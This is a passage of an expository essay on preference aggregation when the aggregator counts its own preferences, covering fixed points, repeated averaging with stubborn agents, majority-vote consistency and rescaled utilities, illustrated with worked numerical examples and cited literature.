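# Counting the aggregator's own preferences: self-reference and fixed points in preference aggregation

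## What does it mean for an aggregator to count its own preferences?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking of the options open to them. Elections, hiring committees and families choosing a holiday all do it. Economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers study it, mostly to find out which methods are fair, or even consistent. The aggregator is the person, institution or procedure that does the combining. People usually don't ask what the aggregator wants, but many aggregators belong to the group they serve. A committee chair often has a vote, and a utilitarian who tries to do the best for everyone is also part of that group.

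Self-inclusion means that the aggregator's own preferences are among the inputs. This is usually harmless, but it becomes circular when the aggregator wants only what the combined ranking recommends. We cannot specify its preferences without the ranking, which we cannot compute without its preferences.

### Orderings, utilities and rules

The simplest description of what someone wants is a preference ordering, which ranks options without showing how strongly the person prefers one to another. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow requires that the person be able to compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. He also requires that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, find x at least as good as z.

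An aggregation rule is a function that takes everyone's preferences and returns a combined ranking or utility. It is not itself a ranking, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out, but a recipe that yields a ranking for every possible set of individual rankings. One of their examples is the Eurovision Song Contest, where a country's favourite song earns 12 points, the next 10, then 8, 7 and so on down to 1, and the points add up across countries. Their definition also admits some degenerate rules, such as a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking, and a rule that returns the same ranking whatever anybody thinks. Majority voting is simpler than Eurovision but can fail to return an ordering at all. If three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. (Arrow's impossibility theorem extends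 this difficulty to a wide class of rules that use only rankings.)

Adding up preferences requires numbers, which a utility function supplies. It measures how much a person wants each thing by the risks they would take to get it. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. The banana gets 1 and the coconut gets 0. If Ann is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If she is indifferent between the strawberry and a 20% chance of a banana, otherwise a coconut, it gets 0.2.

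The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the banana gets 30 and the coconut gets 10, then the strawberry, which Ann values the same as a coin toss between them, gets 20, and all her choices stay the same. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

This freedom is harmless for one person, but with two people it raises the question of whose unit is bigger. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which would naturally go to the friend who would gain most from going. This choice compares differences in utility. A rule that favours the worst-off person needs to compare levels, meaning who is better off overall. A rule that adds up utilities needs only the differences, so everyone's utility must be in the same unit, but each person's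 zero can be set anywhere.

Suppose three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must decide what to do with a vacant plot, and their utilities are already measured in a common unit.

| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum, equal weights | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Sum, Ada's weight tripled | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With equal weights the playground wins, but if Ada's weight is tripled, the garden wins. Adding 10 to each of Ben's numbers raises all three totals by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the zero point of each person's utility scale does not matter. The unit does matter, because tripling Ada's weight has the same effect as measuring her utility in a unit one third the size. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes the general point that within expected utility theory the weights cannot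 be separated from the utility scales.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add at all, rather than multiply, or look only at the worst-off? The best-known answer is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has two assumptions. Each individual, and also a "social observer" who ranks outcomes on behalf of all, must handle risk consistently, in the way that lets a utility function like Ann's represent their choices. And the observer must respect unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, the observer prefers it. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, gives the formula with a free constant, which for any gamble p reads

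W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the observer's utility and every weight a is positive.

The core of the proof, following Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, adds a second person, Bob, with the same best and worst fruit as Ann, and sets the observer's scale so that bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. The observer gives "an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob" some score x. The proof then compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann faces the same odds in both tosses, and so does Bob, so by unanimity the two tosses are equally good. The first is worth half of x. The second is worth half the score of an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob, plus half the score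 of a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob. So x is the sum of those two scores, which turn out to be Ann's utility for the apple and Bob's utility for the strawberry, each multiplied by a weight.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem is a result about representation with little ethical content, because the utilities in the sum describe choices under risk and aren't based on an independent idea of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer him in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from a traditional utilitarian sum of welfare and show that, if it can be extended to gambles under Harsanyi's conditions, any other observer who meets those conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. The dispute is about how to interpret the utilities and doesn't affect the additive form, which is what matters for self-inclusion.

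Fleurbaey and Mongin number the individuals 1 to n and give the observer a separate set of preferences. The theorem allows the observer to be one of the n individuals but doesn't require it. Harsanyi did think of the observer as a particular person. In a note to the 1955 paper, he explains that "social" preferences always means some given individual's judgments about social welfare.

### Three places for the aggregator to stand

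Suppose a fourth person, Dana, does the sums for the three neighbours. If Dana is a mediator from another town, she has an aggregation rule and three inputs, and whatever she herself wants stays out of it. Harsanyi's theorem often appears in this form. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how a benevolent AI should combine people's wishes, assumes that "every person, and the FAI" handles risk consistently, so the AI appears as something separate from the people it serves. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought further.)

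If Dana also lives on the street and owns a car, she gets 0 from a garden or a playground and 1 from a car park. Adding her numbers to the table as a fourth row changes the equal-weight totals to 1.0, 1.9 and 2.2, so the car park wins. Logically, the only change is that n has grown by one, since Dana could have written down her row before she looked at anybody else's. There may still be practical concerns about a conflict of interest or about whether she reports her own tastes honestly.

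The third Dana also lives on the street, but she has no stake in the plot. Asked what she wants, she answers that she wants whatever is best for the street, counting everyone, herself included. Her row is then supposed to be identical to the row of totals, and the row of totals includes hers. Of the three Danas only this one makes the definition circular. With 0 as the aggregator's index and F as the aggregation rule, her situation is

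U₀ = F(U₁, …, Uₙ, U₀).

The unknown, U₀, appears on both sides of the equation, which is not a problem in itself, since many solvable equations have this form. If we hold the other people's utilities fixed, F becomes a function of U₀ alone, and a solution is a fixed point of that function, an input that it returns unchanged. Whether one exists depends on F, as Dana's entry for the playground shows. We call that entry d, and the other three still total 1.9.

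- If the rule is a plain sum, d = 1.9 + d, and no number will do.
- If the rule counts Dana at half weight, d = 1.9 + d/2, and the only answer is 3.8.
- If the rule returns the highest utility that anyone has, d = max(0.4, 0.5, 1, d), and every number from 1 upwards will do.

If Dana's entry for the playground starts at 0 and each total becomes her new entry, the entries under half weight run 1.9, 2.85, 3.325 and settle towards 3.8, while under the plain sum they run 1.9, 3.8, 5.7 and never settle. Half weight also gives 2 for the garden and 2.4 for the car park, so Dana ends up with an ordinary set of preferences, with the playground first, then the car park, then the garden.

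The same is true if Dana has a ranking instead of a utility function, and her ranking is whatever the rule returns. If the rule is a dictatorship with Dana as dictator, every ranking is a fixed point, so "I want what the rule recommends" leaves her preferences completely open. If the rule always returns the same ranking, that ranking is the only fixed point. If the rule reverses Dana's ranking and she is not allowed ties, there is no fixed point. So the description "whatever the rule recommends" may fit no preference, one preference or many.

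### Tastes and values

How someone comes to have such a preference depends on what the rule takes as input. Arrow separates a person's tastes, which order states of society by that person's own direct consumption, from their values, which add general standards of equity and anything else they think relevant. Dana owns a car and has a taste for the car park, but on reflection she might still hold that the residents owe the street's children a playground.

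Arrow admits that the line between tastes and values is blurred. Someone who enjoys looking at a neighbour's well-kept lawn gets a pleasure much like that of having one. The formal theory also doesn't distinguish a dislike of factory smoke over one's own grounds from a horror of heathens in Central Africa. Deciding which of these should count is itself a value judgment, and philosophers have argued at length for leaving some of them out. Arrow chose values as the input to the rule, though he noted that the market registers only tastes. In looking for a fully general theory, he included "values about values".

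Counting the aggregator's own preferences can be circular if the inputs are overall values, because a person's overall values may include a view about the aggregate, and in the extreme case may consist of nothing else. Tastes avoid this problem, since what Dana herself would use or enjoy is settled before aggregation.

Most values, however, do not make the definition circular, even when they concern other people. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, splits each person's utility into a part that depends on the person's own outcome and a part that depends on what happens to others. A rich voter who favours higher taxes on the rich loses on the first part and gains on the second. Both parts are functions of outcomes, so the voter can write down all of these preferences in advance, including moral convictions, and the rule can treat them like any other input.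 Mori contrasts such preferences with ones that depend on other people's preferences. An aggregator's own preferences can create a circle only if they depend on what others want or on the verdict itself.

Arrow's definition of a rule implicitly excludes this case because the inputs must be already specified orderings, one per person. "Whatever the rule returns" is not an ordering until someone solves Dana's equation, so she has nothing to submit before then.

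Two critics in the 1950s, Abram Bergson and Ian Little, raised a related problem, which Saito recounts in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*. They asked why the members of a society, who each have their own values, should accept the combined ordering as their own value judgment. Arrow conceded in 1963 that the rule describes a social decision process and not, strictly speaking, any individual's judgment of welfare. On that reading, nobody has to adopt the combined ordering as their own preference, so no circularity arises.

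Harsanyi avoided the problem differently, by distinguishing the "subjective" preferences people act on from the "ethical" preferences they hold when they judge impartially. In Harsanyi's view, Arrow's values still belong with the subjective kind, which is why Arrow could not explain how a person can consistently accept a social ranking that conflicts with those values. In a 1982 passage quoted in *Individual preferences and social justice*, Harsanyi set out definitions that run in one direction, from personal preferences to each individual's utility, and from individual utilities to social utility. If Ann is the observer, her personal preferences therefore count in the sum and she also works out the total, which need not match those preferences. This works for anyone who has personal preferences to include. The third Dana has none, and if her ethical preferences go into the sum instead, she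 faces the equation again.

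## What happens when one agent takes the sum of everyone's preferences as its own?

The third Dana had no tastes of her own to enter, but the narrator of a puzzle from an online forum does. The narrator converts to preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, and concludes that their own goals should change to match. So the narrator replaces their utility function with the average of everyone's, including their own. But this changes one of the utility functions in the average, so the narrator has to average again.

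### Averaging with Alice

The puzzle has two people, the narrator and Alice, and two possible outcomes, A and B. Alice values A at 10 and B at 5, and she never changes her mind. The narrator initially values A at 3 and B at 6, and so prefers B.

The average of 3 and 10 is 6.5, and the average of 6 and 5 is 5.5, so the narrator already prefers A after one round. The second round gives 8.25 and 5.25, and the third gives 9.125 and 5.125. Each round halves the distance between the narrator's numbers and Alice's, so after k rounds the narrator values A at 10 − 7/2ᵏ and B at 5 + 1/2ᵏ, which approach 10 and 5 as k grows.

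That limit is also the only fixed point, since u = (u + 10)/2 has the single solution u = 10, and the same calculation for B gives 5. This case is well behaved by the standards of the previous section, because there is exactly one answer and repeated updating approaches it. The problem is that the answer is Alice's utility function. A narrator who started at 1,000 for A and −50 for B would approach the same values.

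### Why the aggregator's own weight cancels

The same thing happens in larger groups and with unequal weights. Suppose the aggregator's utility is a weighted sum that includes itself:

U₀ = w₀U₀ + w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ.

If w₀ is below 1, we can subtract w₀U₀ from both sides and divide by what is left:

U₀ = (w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ) / (1 − w₀).

The numerator contains only other people's utilities, and dividing it by a positive number changes the unit but not the ranking of outcomes. An aggregator that counts itself therefore ranks outcomes exactly as it would if it left itself out. When Dana counted her own utility at half weight, for example, her utility for each option was double her neighbours' total. If the rule is a plain average over the aggregator and n others, the solution is the average of the n others' utilities. If Alice is the only other person, the aggregator's utilities equal Alice's.

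Putting more weight on oneself only slows the change. If the narrator puts 0.9 on their own current utility and 0.1 on Alice's, their utilities still approach 10 and 5, but they don't switch from B to A until the fifth round. At 0.99, they switch in the forty-seventh. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, found something similar in a model where people repeatedly adopt the average opinion of their neighbours. When everyone also gave the same fixed share of weight to their own previous opinion, the group settled on the same final opinion as it did without that weight.

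The method fails at w₀ = 1 because U₀ cancels from both sides, leaving only the condition that the weighted sum of the other people's utilities is zero. If that condition is false, as it is for Dana's neighbours, no U₀ solves the equation. If it is true, for instance because everyone else has weight zero, every U₀ solves it.

When w₀ is above 1, there is a solution again, but it reverses the neighbours' combined ranking. If Dana counts herself double, her value for the playground must satisfy d = 1.9 + 2d, so d = −1.9. The garden comes out at −1.0 and the car park at −1.2. She would also never reach these values by updating. Starting from 0, her value for the playground goes to 1.9, 5.7, 13.3 and keeps growing. The fixed point therefore makes sense as a summary of what the group wants only if w₀ is below 1.

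### Counting Alice more than once

After one round, the narrator's original tastes and Alice's preferences each have half the weight. After two rounds the split is a quarter to three quarters, and after three it is an eighth to seven eighths. The narrator meant to treat the two of them equally, but does so only in the first round. From then on the narrator's own entry already contains some of Alice's preferences, and averaging it with hers counts her again. (If Alice updated too, both would reach 6.5 and 5.5 in the first round and stay there.)

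People can make a similar mistake with beliefs. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) describes Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their arguments, Adam is 80% confident that it is and Beatrice is 40% confident. Lewis argues that both should move to 60%, because an outsider who knew only that they were equally reliable would have no reason to favour either. Adam may then be tempted to adjust the 60% back towards his own reading of the evidence, but this would count his reading twice, since his 80% already summarised it.

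The narrator's error favours the other person. If Adam made it, he would treat 60% as his own opinion, average it with Beatrice's original 40% to get 50%, then 45%, and eventually adopt her view entirely. To avoid such confusions, *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two numbers apart. Adam is still 80% confident by his own lights and 60% confident all things considered. The 80% is usually more useful to report, because other people can then do their own averaging.

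The parallel isn't perfect. Adam and Beatrice are both estimating a fact about a tree, and splitting the difference reduces their expected error. The narrator and Alice aren't estimating anything, so the case for averaging their preferences has to come from fairness. But if fairness means equal weight, it is a reason to stop averaging after one round.

Richard Hare gave a well-known account of how someone might take on other people's preferences in a single round. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz 2009) explains it with a teacher who would like to cycle to the office, where two students, John and Mary, are waiting and would rather the teacher drove. The teacher's preference for cycling has strength 4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths 3 and 2. To reach a moral judgment, the teacher imagines being John, with John's desires as well as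 his circumstances, and then being Mary. Hare thought that nobody can fully know what they would want in another person's position without acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen to them in that position. So the teacher now has three preferences to balance, and since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, the teacher drives.

In this account the original 4 stays in the sum, and the teacher does the sum only once. Repeating it could change the decision. If the preference for cycling had strength 6, the first sum would give 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, and the teacher would cycle. Using that 1 as the teacher's new preference would give 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, and the teacher would drive.

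Rabinowicz is mainly concerned with a gap in Hare's argument. The preferences that the teacher acquires are about imaginary situations, in which the teacher is John or Mary. Cycling to work today doesn't frustrate a preference about what should happen if one were John, so there is no conflict yet. Hare also required a moral judgment to be the same for all three situations, but this helps only when there is one student. With two, the preference of strength 4 is compared with the 3 and the 2 separately and outweighs each, although together they outweigh it. So even if the teacher acquires all the right preferences, it is unclear why they should add up to a new overall preference about what to do today.

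### Keeping a private share

Instead of stopping after one round, the narrator could go on updating but reserve a fixed share, s, for their original tastes. The rest goes to the average of Alice's utility and the narrator's own current utility. For outcome A, the narrator's utility must then satisfy

u = 3s + (1 − s)(u + 10)/2, which gives u = (6s + 10(1 − s)) / (1 + s).

For outcome B, the same steps give (12s + 5(1 − s)) / (1 + s). The results for several values of s, next to the other methods, are:

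| Narrator's method | A | B | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 3 | 6 | B |
| One round | 6.5 | 5.5 | A |
| Repeated, no private share | 10 | 5 | A |
| Repeated, private share of 10% | 8.73 | 5.18 | A |
| Repeated, private share of one third | 6.5 | 5.5 | A |
| Repeated, private share of one half | 5.33 | 5.67 | B |

With a private share of one third, the narrator's original tastes, the narrator's current utility and Alice's utility each get a third of the weight. The narrator's current utility cancels, as always, and the other two have equal weight, which is the same result as stopping after one round. The narrator needs a private share above 5/11, or about 45%, to keep preferring B.

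Reserving even a small share for the narrator's original tastes keeps them from vanishing. With 10% reserved, they end up with about 18% of the weight, because the narrator's current utility also contains some of them. This extra weight shrinks as the group grows. In a group of a hundred where only the narrator updates, a reserved share of 10% becomes about 10.1%.

One can think of the private share as a reluctance to change. In Ghaderi and Srikant's model, people are penalised both for disagreeing with their neighbours and for moving away from their initial opinion, and K is the weight on the second penalty. If Alice is the narrator's only neighbour, K = 1 puts the narrator at 6.5 and 5.5 again, while K = 3 gives 4.75 and 5.75, so B wins.

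There is some evidence that people behave like this when they influence one another's opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which people keep mixing other people's opinions with a constant opinion of their own, usually the one they started with. Unlike most such models, it has been validated experimentally, in small and medium-sized groups. But a description of how people form opinions doesn't establish how large a private share is permissible for a utilitarian. If everyone's preferences are supposed to count equally, the share for two people should be one third, and any other figure needs a separate justification.

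### People who refuse to update

The post presents the puzzle as a strong objection to preference utilitarianism. In a society of perfect utilitarians, one person who refuses to update her preferences can get everyone else to adopt them, whatever they are, because the others feel morally obliged to update theirs. The post compares this to Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism expects people to set aside the projects that give their lives meaning whenever the sum of everyone's preferences goes against them. Williams's agents still have the projects they set aside, but after enough rounds of updating, the narrator no longer wants B at all.

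The mathematics supports the claim about the lone refuser. Proskurnikov and Tempo analyse the French-DeGroot model, in which each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. A member who puts all the weight on their own opinion never changes it, and is called stubborn. If the stubborn members influence everyone else, directly or through other people, all opinions converge, and the stubborn members' opinions fully determine the final ones. In that case, if there is only one stubborn member, everyone ends up agreeing with that person.

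Updating still settles if there are several people like Alice, although the post also suggests that it might never do so. In one of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples, a person gives equal weight to themselves and to two stubborn people, and ends up exactly halfway between the two. Suppose Victor, who values A at 0 and B at 9, joins Alice in refusing to update. The narrator then ends up at 5 for A and 7 for B, the averages of Alice's and Victor's numbers. So under equal weights, the refusers' preferences count equally and the updaters' original preferences don't affect the result. This is alarming if one person in a group of a hundred refuses to update, but less so if sixty do.

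To see how much the number of rounds matters, suppose ninety-nine people start with the narrator's tastes, 3 for A and 6 for B, and Alice is the hundredth. Everyone except Alice averages the utilities of all hundred.

| Method used by the ninety-nine | Alice's weight in the result | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1% | 3.07 | 5.99 |
| Repeated, private share of 10% | 8.3% | 3.58 | 5.92 |
| Repeated, private share of 1% | 49.7% | 6.48 | 5.50 |
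| Repeated, no private share | 100% | 10 | 5 |

If they stop after one round, Alice has the same influence as anybody else and B wins easily. If they continue with no private share, the ninety-nine people out of a hundred who initially preferred B all switch to A in the forty-seventh round. A private share of 10% is enough to keep B ahead, but Alice still gets about eight times an equal share of the weight. With a private share of 1%, she counts for almost as much as the other ninety-nine combined. So a private share guarantees that people's original tastes survive, but people may still be treated unequally.

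### Which replies work

One possible reply is that nothing has gone wrong, because someone who wants only to satisfy everyone's preferences has no other aim to pull them away from what the others want, and so ends up agreeing with Alice. This is consistent, and it correctly describes the third Dana, who had no other aims to begin with, but the narrator did have other aims. The reply also makes satisfying people suspiciously easy. A was worth 13 to the two of them together at the start and is worth 20 after all the updating, although nothing about A has improved.

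Another reply is that no updating happens, because a true preference utilitarian's utility function is already at the fixed point. This removes the rounds, but the fixed point is still 10 and 5, and refusers still determine it.

A better reply is that the inputs should be base preferences, the ones people had before adopting any rule for combining them. The narrator then enters 3 and 6 every time they do the calculation, and always gets 6.5 and 5.5. Alice counts once, and refusing to update gains her nothing. Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, build a similar restriction into their model of group decisions, such as a family choosing a restaurant. A person's weight on themselves always applies to their "intrinsic" utility, the part that depends only on the option. In one version of the model, people also care about their neighbours'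 intrinsic utilities, and in another they care about their neighbours' total utilities, which may depend on other people's. Alice cares about nobody else's utility, so both versions give the narrator 6.5 and 5.5 at equal weights.

This reply works, but it requires someone to identify the base preferences. The numbers 3 and 6 look no more basic than 6.5 and 5.5, and differ only in how the narrator arrived at them. Salehi-Abari and colleagues suggest comparing what people choose alone with what they choose in company. A person who watches horror films alone but prefers action films with a certain group of friends has an intrinsic preference for horror. This test is sensible for films but less useful for moral convictions, which people also act on when they are alone. Participants in the forum discussion sometimes took base preferences to mean self-regarding ones, which is a different restriction.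 Someone may have wanted the hungry to have food long before hearing of utilitarianism, and counting only self-regarding desires would ignore much of what an altruist like Gandhi wanted.

A more basic objection is that if the narrator now values A at 6.5 and B at 5.5, nobody has the preferences 3 and 6 any more, and it is unclear why a preference utilitarian should care about them. But the narrator did not have to rewrite their utility function, because people can follow a moral theory without changing what they want. The narrator can go on preferring B, recognise that A has the higher total (13 against 11), and help to bring about A. Then 3 and 6 are still the narrator's actual preferences, and there is no reason for a second round.

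This answer conflicts with how many economists use "utility", which is to mean whatever a person's choices reveal. By that definition, a narrator who reliably chooses A over B prefers A. To say that they prefer B, we need evidence other than their choices. Harsanyi's distinction between ethical and subjective preferences allows for someone who prefers B but chooses A, but it doesn't explain why they would act on their ethical preferences.

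One explanation is that the narrator and Alice have made a deal. When the narrator chooses A, the narrator gives up 3 and Alice gains 5. If another choice reverses the stakes, so that the narrator stands to gain 5 and Alice to lose 3, deciding both choices by the total leaves each of them 2 better off than if each had won the choice where they had less at stake. Neither has to change what they want to agree to this, and if Alice won't cooperate, the narrator can exclude her. But such a deal protects only people who have something to offer in return. If the choice between A and B were the only one they ever faced, the narrator would have nothing to gain from agreeing to A.

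## Is the answer the same when votes are counted or utilities rescaled?

The aggregator's own weight cancelled in the last section because the rule was a sum, so we could subtract the aggregator's share from both sides. Committees and electorates usually count votes instead, and we cannot subtract one vote from the outcome in the same way. Economists who add utilities often rescale them first, so that nobody dominates by using bigger numbers. If the aggregator wants whatever the rule recommends, either procedure can produce several self-consistent answers or none.

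### Voting for whatever wins

Suppose eleven residents are voting on closing the street to cars, and one of them, Dana, wants to vote for whatever the majority of all eleven decides. If the other ten split 6–4 in favour, the proposal passes whatever she does, so only a yes vote is consistent. If they split 5–5, voting yes, voting no and abstaining are all consistent, because a yes vote passes the proposal, a no vote defeats it, and abstaining leaves a tie, which matches her abstention.

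Adding utilities would have given only one answer here. If each yes is +1 and each no is −1, the ten residents sum to 0. With Dana at half weight, her utility must satisfy d = 0 + d/2, so d = 0 and she is indifferent. Any leaning she started with would halve in each round of updating. Under majority rule her leaning wouldn't shrink, because a single vote decides a tie.

Changing the rule doesn't help much. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of deciding between two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and is "positively responsive". *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote* (Poplawski, 2018) explains that the last condition means that if the vote is tied and one voter changes sides, the side they join wins. Suppose we drop this condition and require a lead of two votes for any decision. At 5–5, Dana's only consistent ballot is now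 to abstain. But if eleven other residents split 6–5, a yes from Dana makes it 7–5 and the proposal passes, while an abstention leaves it at 6–5 with no decision, so both are consistent. The ambiguity now arises where one vote tips the outcome under the new rule.

Giving Dana extra votes makes the problem worse, because both yes and no are consistent whenever the others' lead is smaller than her number of votes. For example, if she has three votes and the ten others split 6–4 in favor, she can carry the proposal 9–4 or defeat it 7–6.

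### The three-voter cycle

With more than two options, the aggregator's ballot is a ranking, and majority voting may not produce one. The three voters from the first section rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2–1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same example. Suppose Dana joins as a fourth voter who can break ties, as many chairs can, and her ballot is whatever ranking results.

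Suppose she submits A-B-C. Her vote increases the majorities for A over B and for B over C to 3–1. It also turns the majority for C over A into a 2–2 tie, which she breaks in favour of A. The result is A-B-C, so her ballot is consistent.

Now suppose she submits the reverse, C-B-A. The majority for C over A becomes 3–1. The other two pairs are tied at 2–2, and she breaks the ties in favour of B over A and C over B. The result is C-B-A, which is also consistent. Each majority among her neighbours is by a single vote, so Dana either adds to it or ties it and then breaks the tie her own way. All six strict orderings are therefore consistent, and her neighbours' preferences don't narrow them down.

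This result depends on the tie-breaking power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* define pairwise majority so that a tie counts as indifference. Under that definition, the result matches Dana's ranking only if she sides with the majority on every pair. If she opposes a 2–1 majority, the result is indifference, and if she is indifferent, the majority prevails. But siding with all three majorities means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is not a ranking. So none of the 13 possible rankings of three options, ties included, is consistent.

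The ambiguity can also arise without a cycle. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, three bears choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa prefers hot to warm to cold, Mama prefers cold to warm to hot, and Baby prefers warm to hot to cold. Majorities of 2–1 put warm first, hot second and cold third. The table compares this case with the cycle and with a larger cycle in which two people hold each of the three rankings.

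| The others' preferences | Dana's consistent rankings if ties count as indifference | Dana's consistent rankings if she breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters in a cycle | None | All six strict rankings |
| Six voters in a cycle | None | None |
| Three bears | Only warm, hot, cold | All six strict rankings |

In the larger cycle each majority is 4–2, and Dana can only reduce it to 4–3, so the cycle remains whatever ranking she submits. With the bears, the majorities already form a ranking that she can adopt, but a casting vote makes every other strict ranking consistent as well.

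The bears avoid a cycle because their preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting on such preferences always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd. If it is even, one can add a "phantom voter", which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. Its ranking is also single-peaked and stays the same whatever the real voters prefer. Suppose two people rank the options C-A-B and B-C-A, so they agree only that C is better than A. If Dana joins them and wants whatever ranking the vote produces, she can consistently submit C-A-B, C-B-A or B-C-A. With a phantom voter in her place, only one result is possible, because the phantom's ranking doesn't depend on the outcome.

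### Supporting the winner

Many elections produce only a winner. If Dana wants to support whoever wins, she could find out who would win without her and put that candidate first. This works if an extra vote for the winner never changes the result. Poplawski takes this condition as an axiom for ballots that name a single option, and also requires the rule to treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and ignore abstentions. Under these axioms, an option can win only if it has more votes than each of the others. Dana can then always consistently vote for the option that would have won without her, though in a close race she may have other consistent ballots too.

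With ranked ballots, a candidate can lose because an extra voter ranks them first. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, show this for several well-known rules, including Coombs's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places until someone has a majority of first places. In their example, two people vote C-A-D-B, and one person each votes A-B-D-C, A-D-B-C, B-C-D-A and C-B-A-D. B and C have two last places each, so both are removed, and A beats D by 5–1. If a seventh person votes A-D-C-B, B has three last places and only B is removed. C then has four of the seven first places and wins.

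If Dana is the seventh voter, her support for A causes C to win. She can switch her support to C, who then wins immediately, and her ballot is consistent. But the group would have chosen A without her. If she had instead kept A first and moved C to the bottom of her ballot, A would have won. So A and C are both possible answers. Which one she reaches depends on the lower part of her ballot, and wanting to support the winner doesn't determine how she fills that in.

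Under some rules, first-place support never hurts a candidate in this way. Holliday and Pacuit list instant-runoff voting and every rule that awards points by position, such as Eurovision's. In their simulations of other rules, the problem became more frequent with more candidates and rarer with more voters, mainly because one ballot seldom affects the result of a large election.

The problem is partly unavoidable for rules that respect majorities, meaning rules that always elect a candidate who beats every rival one-to-one and never elect one who loses to every rival. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability* (Holliday, 2026) shows that under any such rule, there are elections in which an extra voter who ranks a winner first makes that candidate lose, or makes a sole winner share the win.

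Holliday also discusses "resolvability", the requirement that one extra ballot can turn any tied winner into the sole winner. The Borda count, which gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, meets this requirement. If two candidates tie, whichever one Dana puts first wins outright, so she can consistently support either. Resolvability is attractive because it makes ties easy to break, but here that also gives Dana more than one answer.

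### Rescaled utilities

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights in the sum of utilities. One way to set them is relative utilitarianism, which *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) defines as rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Someone who is indifferent between all the options is assigned a utility of 0 for each one.

Suppose Ada wants a garden on the vacant plot and Ben wants a car park. Ada's utilities are 1 for the garden and 0 for the car park, and Ben's are the reverse. Ada speaks for 70% of the street and Ben for 30%, so we give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Dana's utility is the weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and is itself included in that sum with weight 1.

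If Dana favours the garden, it scores 1.7 and the car park 0.3. Rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, the utilities she started with. If she favours the car park, the garden scores 0.7 and the car park 1.3, which become 0 and 1. So the majority's ranking and its reverse are both self-consistent. Indifference isn't self-consistent, because the totals would be 0.7 and 0.3 and Dana would favour the garden.

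Rescaling causes this. We can see why by halving all three weights, which doesn't change the rescaled result, and then leaving out the rescaling. If g is how much more Dana values the garden than the car park, then g = 0.2 + 0.5g, and the only solution is 0.4. If she starts at −1, fully in favour of the car park, she moves to −0.3, then 0.05, then 0.225, and approaches 0.4. With rescaling, the first step also takes her to −0.3, but the rule then stretches this back to −1. This happens every round, so her neighbours' influence never builds up.

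With only two options, a rescaled utility shows only which option someone prefers, so this is a weighted vote. Dana is like the voter with three ballots. Her weight of 1 exceeds the garden's lead of 0.4, so she can consistently choose either option. If her weight were below 0.4, only choosing the garden would be consistent.

With more options, we can find every solution with a little algebra. Let T be the other people's total for each option, w Dana's weight and u her rescaled utility. Let m be the lowest of the totals T + wu, and R the gap between the lowest and the highest. For u to be consistent, subtracting m from each total and dividing by R must give u back, so

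T + wu = Ru + m, or (R − w)u = T − m.

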